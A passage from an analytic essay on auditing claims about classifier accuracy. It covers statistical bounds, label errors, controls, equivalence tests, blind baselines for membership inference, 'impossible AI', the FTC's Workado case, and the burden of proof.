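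This holds for any population and follows from McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about quantities that no single observation can change much. The table shows what an observed overlap of 30% would prove.

| Requests sampled from each class | True overlap is at least | TV is at most | Highest true positive rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5% | 0.945 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 12.7% | 0.873 | 92.3% |
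| 1,000 | 24.5% | 0.755 | 80.5% |
| 10,000 | 28.3% | 0.717 | 76.7% |

Fifty requests of each kind are too few to refute the promise, but 100 are enough. Finding the malicious ones can require labeling many more requests. If 1% of requests are malicious, somebody has to label about 100,000 randomly sampled requests to find 1,000 malicious ones.

True labels are harder to get, because the text doesn't record what the sender intended. The auditor might use accounts that the platform has already investigated. But if the vendor's filter flagged those accounts, the sample will lack malicious requests that look innocent, and the overlap between the two classes will seem smaller than it is. If investigators mistakenly label some curious people as malicious, the overlap will seem larger than it is, which is unfair to the vendor.

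The harm from mistaken labels has a limit. Let e be the share of requests labelled malicious that are really benign, or the share of malicious requests that are labelled benign, whichever is larger. Let d be the larger of the corresponding shares for the other class: requests labelled benign that are really malicious, and benign requests that are labelled malicious. Then

true TV ≤ measured TV + e + d,

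whichever requests the mistakes affect. For the vendor's promise to survive a measured TV of 0.70, e and d would have to add up to at least 20 percentage points. With samples of 1,000, the limit on TV is 0.755, so 14.5 points could be enough. When malicious requests are rare, a small number of missed ones can have this effect. If investigators correctly label 1,000 of 100,000 requests malicious but miss another 200, e is already 17%. The auditor should therefore recheck a random selection of both kinds of label, for example by interviewing senders or finding out what they did next.

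If the vendor responds by giving the filter more information, such as whether the sender has a verified credential, the auditor has to repeat the analysis with the new input.

### Supporting tests

When none of the four routes is available, tests of actual classifiers can still show that a vendor's evidence is weak or that a product does little better than guessing.

Matched pairs test whether a classifier recognizes the promised distinction or something that usually goes with it. They can't prove that the signal is absent from the input, because a classifier may fail on them only because it wasn't suitably trained, as Schwarz's probes did.

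Another test is to remove the supposed signal from the input and measure how much performance drops. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) examines legal test questions built from court records, some of which contained the name of the correct answer. Masking these names lowered the scores of eight of the nine language models by up to 48 points, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 4. Someone who tested only one of the eight might have concluded that the rest of the record contained little useful information. The paper recommends masked tests with more than one model, along with two simple baselines, one that always chooses the most common answer and one that uses keyword search without a model.

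An auditor can also expose a faulty test by running a baseline that never receives the supposed signal. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, studied *membership inference*, the task of telling whether a given text or image was in a model's training data. Published methods query the model for signs that it was trained on the item. Das and colleagues built simple classifiers that had no access to the model and tried them on eight published test collections. The table shows four of these.

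| Test collection | Measure | Best method with access to the model | Classifier without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages) | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| BookMIA (book extracts) | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |

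The classifiers without access did better on all eight collections. In WikiMIA, the training texts were about events before 2017 and the others came from 2023 or later, so just looking for dates identified 52.3% of the training texts. Another collection compared research papers from two successive months, and even there the papers from the second month were about 25 times as likely to contain terms such as "GPT-4", a model OpenAI released that month.

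These results show that high scores on these collections are no evidence that membership inference works, but they don't show that it is impossible. Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers randomly split texts into training and test sets. A classifier that reads only the text can then do no better than guessing, so any advantage over guessing has to come from the model.

Failing to find a signal is weak evidence that none exists unless the search would have detected one. Auditors can check this with a *positive control*, a signal of known strength that they plant in the data. For example, an auditor could add a rare phrase to 10% of the malicious requests. If benign requests never contain the phrase, the total variation distance (TV) between malicious and benign requests is then at least 0.10. If the classifiers miss the phrase, their failure on the original requests is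 uninformative. Even if they find it, they may still be missing a subtler signal in the original requests.

A negative control, which contains no signal, tests for the opposite mistake. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for detecting leaks of the answer into test data, simulated 9,000 datasets with different signal strengths and kinds of leak. In the datasets with no true signal, any performance above chance had to come from a leak, whereas in the others it could also have come from the signal.

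*Equivalence tests* estimate how large an advantage a classifier could still have. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often mistake a statistically non-significant result for proof that an effect is absent. Suppose a classifier flags 52 of 100 malicious requests and 50 of 100 benign ones. The gap of two percentage points isn't significant, but the true gap could easily be 10 points. In an equivalence test, the auditor first chooses the smallest advantage that would matter, then checks whether the data rule out a larger one in either direction. At the usual 5% significance level, these data rule out only gaps above 13.6 points. With the same rates and 1,000 requests of each kind, they would rule out gaps above 5.7 points.

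Choosing the margin after seeing the data would invite abuse. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin that the data support. For an AUROC slightly above one half, this is

margin = AUROC − 0.5 + 1.645 × standard error.

If a classifier's measured AUROC is 0.51 with a standard error of 0.01, its true AUROC is very probably below 0.526, a margin of 0.026 above chance. A larger sample can shrink this margin, but never to zero. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without examining the whole population. An equivalence test also bounds only the performance of the classifier tested, and a better classifier might detect a signal in the same input.

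### AI systems that cannot work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that debates about AI ethics often assume the systems work. It sorts 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims.

Raji and colleagues call a task *conceptually impossible* if the data has no plausible connection to what the system is supposed to predict. Their main example is judging criminality from a person's appearance. A task is *practically impossible* if the concept is sound but developers can't get the data they need. They put many predictive policing tools in this group. These tools forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. They would need accurate records of when and where crimes occur, but victims don't report every crime, and the records depend on where the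 police look. A task can be practically impossible for one developer and not for another. For example, fragmented and error-filled health records in the United States rule out some medical uses there.

Either kind of impossibility can occur even when the input contains a signal. For criminality as an inner trait, the main problem is that nobody can define the label. Predictive policing lacks accurate labels, so nobody can properly measure how often the forecasts are right. An auditor could show that a vendor's accuracy figure has no sound basis, but the forecasts might still be better than chance.

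In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) calls products that attempt such tasks "Impossible AI" and includes software that predicts sexual orientation from faces. Sharma argues that nobody can map a subjective social construct onto physical features. The X-ray results contradict this as a general rule, because race is also a social construct. Classifiers also predicted sexual orientation from dating photographs better than chance. One can reject the theory that faces reveal orientation, or object to such software on privacy grounds, without claiming that the photographs contain no signal.

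Sharma acknowledges that some of these classifications are contentious. Raji and colleagues note that arguments from impossibility can depend on disputed philosophical or moral premises, which makes them hard to use without evidence of other failures. Lawmakers can restrict a product without settling whether its task is impossible. Sharma reports that the European Union's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with exceptions for investigating crimes, and bans the use of biometric data to predict sexual orientation. The privacy reasons for the second ban would be just as strong if the software worked perfectly.

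### The Workado case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers against misleading claims about products. Raji and colleagues explain that the FTC doesn't have to show that the seller meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the claim. In 2025 it used this power against Workado, an Arizona company that sold an AI-text detector.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98.3% accurate. Workado had not built the underlying model or tested it on the marketing copy and other everyday text that its customers submitted. Students in Norway had trained the model on human-written and ChatGPT-written research abstracts for an undergraduate thesis, and had published it with their test results. The 98.3% figure came from their tests on academic text. On non-academic text written by humans and AI, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model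 recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The 53.2% in the FTC's complaint is a true positive rate, but when the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general text, and one of its directors compared the product to a coin toss. If the 53.2% comes from the same test as the 74.5%, and that test had equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the detector wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones. A coin toss would flag half of them, so the detector would have been much better than guessing, though still far worse than advertised.

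The FTC's *Decision and Order* became final in August 2025 and lasts for 20 years. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order requires no payment. Its main terms are:

- Workado may not make claims about how well its products detect AI content unless the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time.
- It must keep its test data and methods, along with its reasons for thinking that the data suit the product's expected uses. It must also keep records of any steps it took to stop training and test data from overlapping.
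- It must email its subscribers about the settlement.
- It must report on its compliance after one year, and then annually for three more years.

Each violation could cost Workado up to $53,088. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to also require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the order's rules on evidence were enough.

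The FTC did not have to prove that 98% accuracy was impossible, because Workado had made the claim about one product and published tests of that product's model contradicted it. The FTC also charged that the claim was unsubstantiated, which depends only on what evidence Workado had.

| What the auditor wants to show | What the auditor has to do |
|---|---|
| The seller had no adequate basis for the figure | Examine the evidence that the seller had when making the claim |
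| The product does not reach the figure | Test the product on representative cases with reliable labels |
| No product with the same input could reach the figure | Complete one of the four proofs |

An argument that the claim was impossible would probably have failed in this case, because the best commercial detector has since scored above 98% on ordinary AI text of reasonable length.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

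*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares an audit to a statistical test, in which the tester rejects a presumption only if the evidence against it is strong. A company benefits from disclosing as little as possible if the auditor presumes that its product meets the requirements, but has a reason to hand over its evidence if the auditor presumes that the product doesn't.

Laws don't always specify which presumption an auditor should start from. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires "statistically significant" bias audits of hiring software without specifying one. A statistically significant result can only reject a presumption, so if auditors start by presuming that the software is fair, no amount of data can produce a statistically significant finding that it is.

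The main argument for putting the burden of proof on sellers is that their task is much easier. A company whose product works can show it with one good test. To prove impossibility, a critic must rule out every classifier anyone could build, and may be unable to do so even if the product is worthless. The seller also usually knows more about the input and the training data.

People may have to prove that a product misjudged them if nobody has to prove that it works. Raji and colleagues describe how the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for people who had taken English tests on behalf of UK visa applicants. The company classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The UK government began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check these results and had not yet asked an outside expert. Experts' later estimates of the error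 rate ranged from 1% to 30%. About 12,500 people appealed against immigration decisions and 3,600 won, but only some of them did so by disproving the accusation of cheating.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in hospitals. In 2017 the health technology company Epic released a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, but a 2021 study measured an AUROC of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling that version. Wang and colleagues argue that software that uses predictions about people's futures to make decisions about them should be considered illegitimate unless its developer can justify it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aircraft certification, also argues that whoever deploys a high-stakes system should show that it remains valid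 and should specify beforehand what evidence would be sufficient.

A strict burden on sellers also has drawbacks. For some tasks, such as detecting strategic deception by AI models, nobody yet has reliable labels. A rule that allowed only classifiers with proven error rates would ban useful filters along with useless ones, and might leave a platform with no filter. Testing also costs money, which large companies can afford more easily than students who publish a free model. Early restrictions can also stop research that might prove useful. Sharma reports that the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called for a ban on emotion recognition in US federal law enforcement but not a general ban, because it thought the technology might have valuable uses that deserved more research.

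These objections are much stronger against a rule that nobody may use a classifier without proof than against a requirement to have evidence for a specific advertised figure, since a seller without evidence can leave the figure out. More serious consequences should also require more evidence. A filter that only chooses which messages a person reads first needs less evidence than one that leads to cancelled visas or accusations of cheating.

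Critics who call a task impossible should have to prove it, because their claim covers future products as well as present ones. If regulators had accepted the radiologists' belief that scans don't reveal race, they might have let hospitals assume, without testing, that diagnostic software couldn't detect race.
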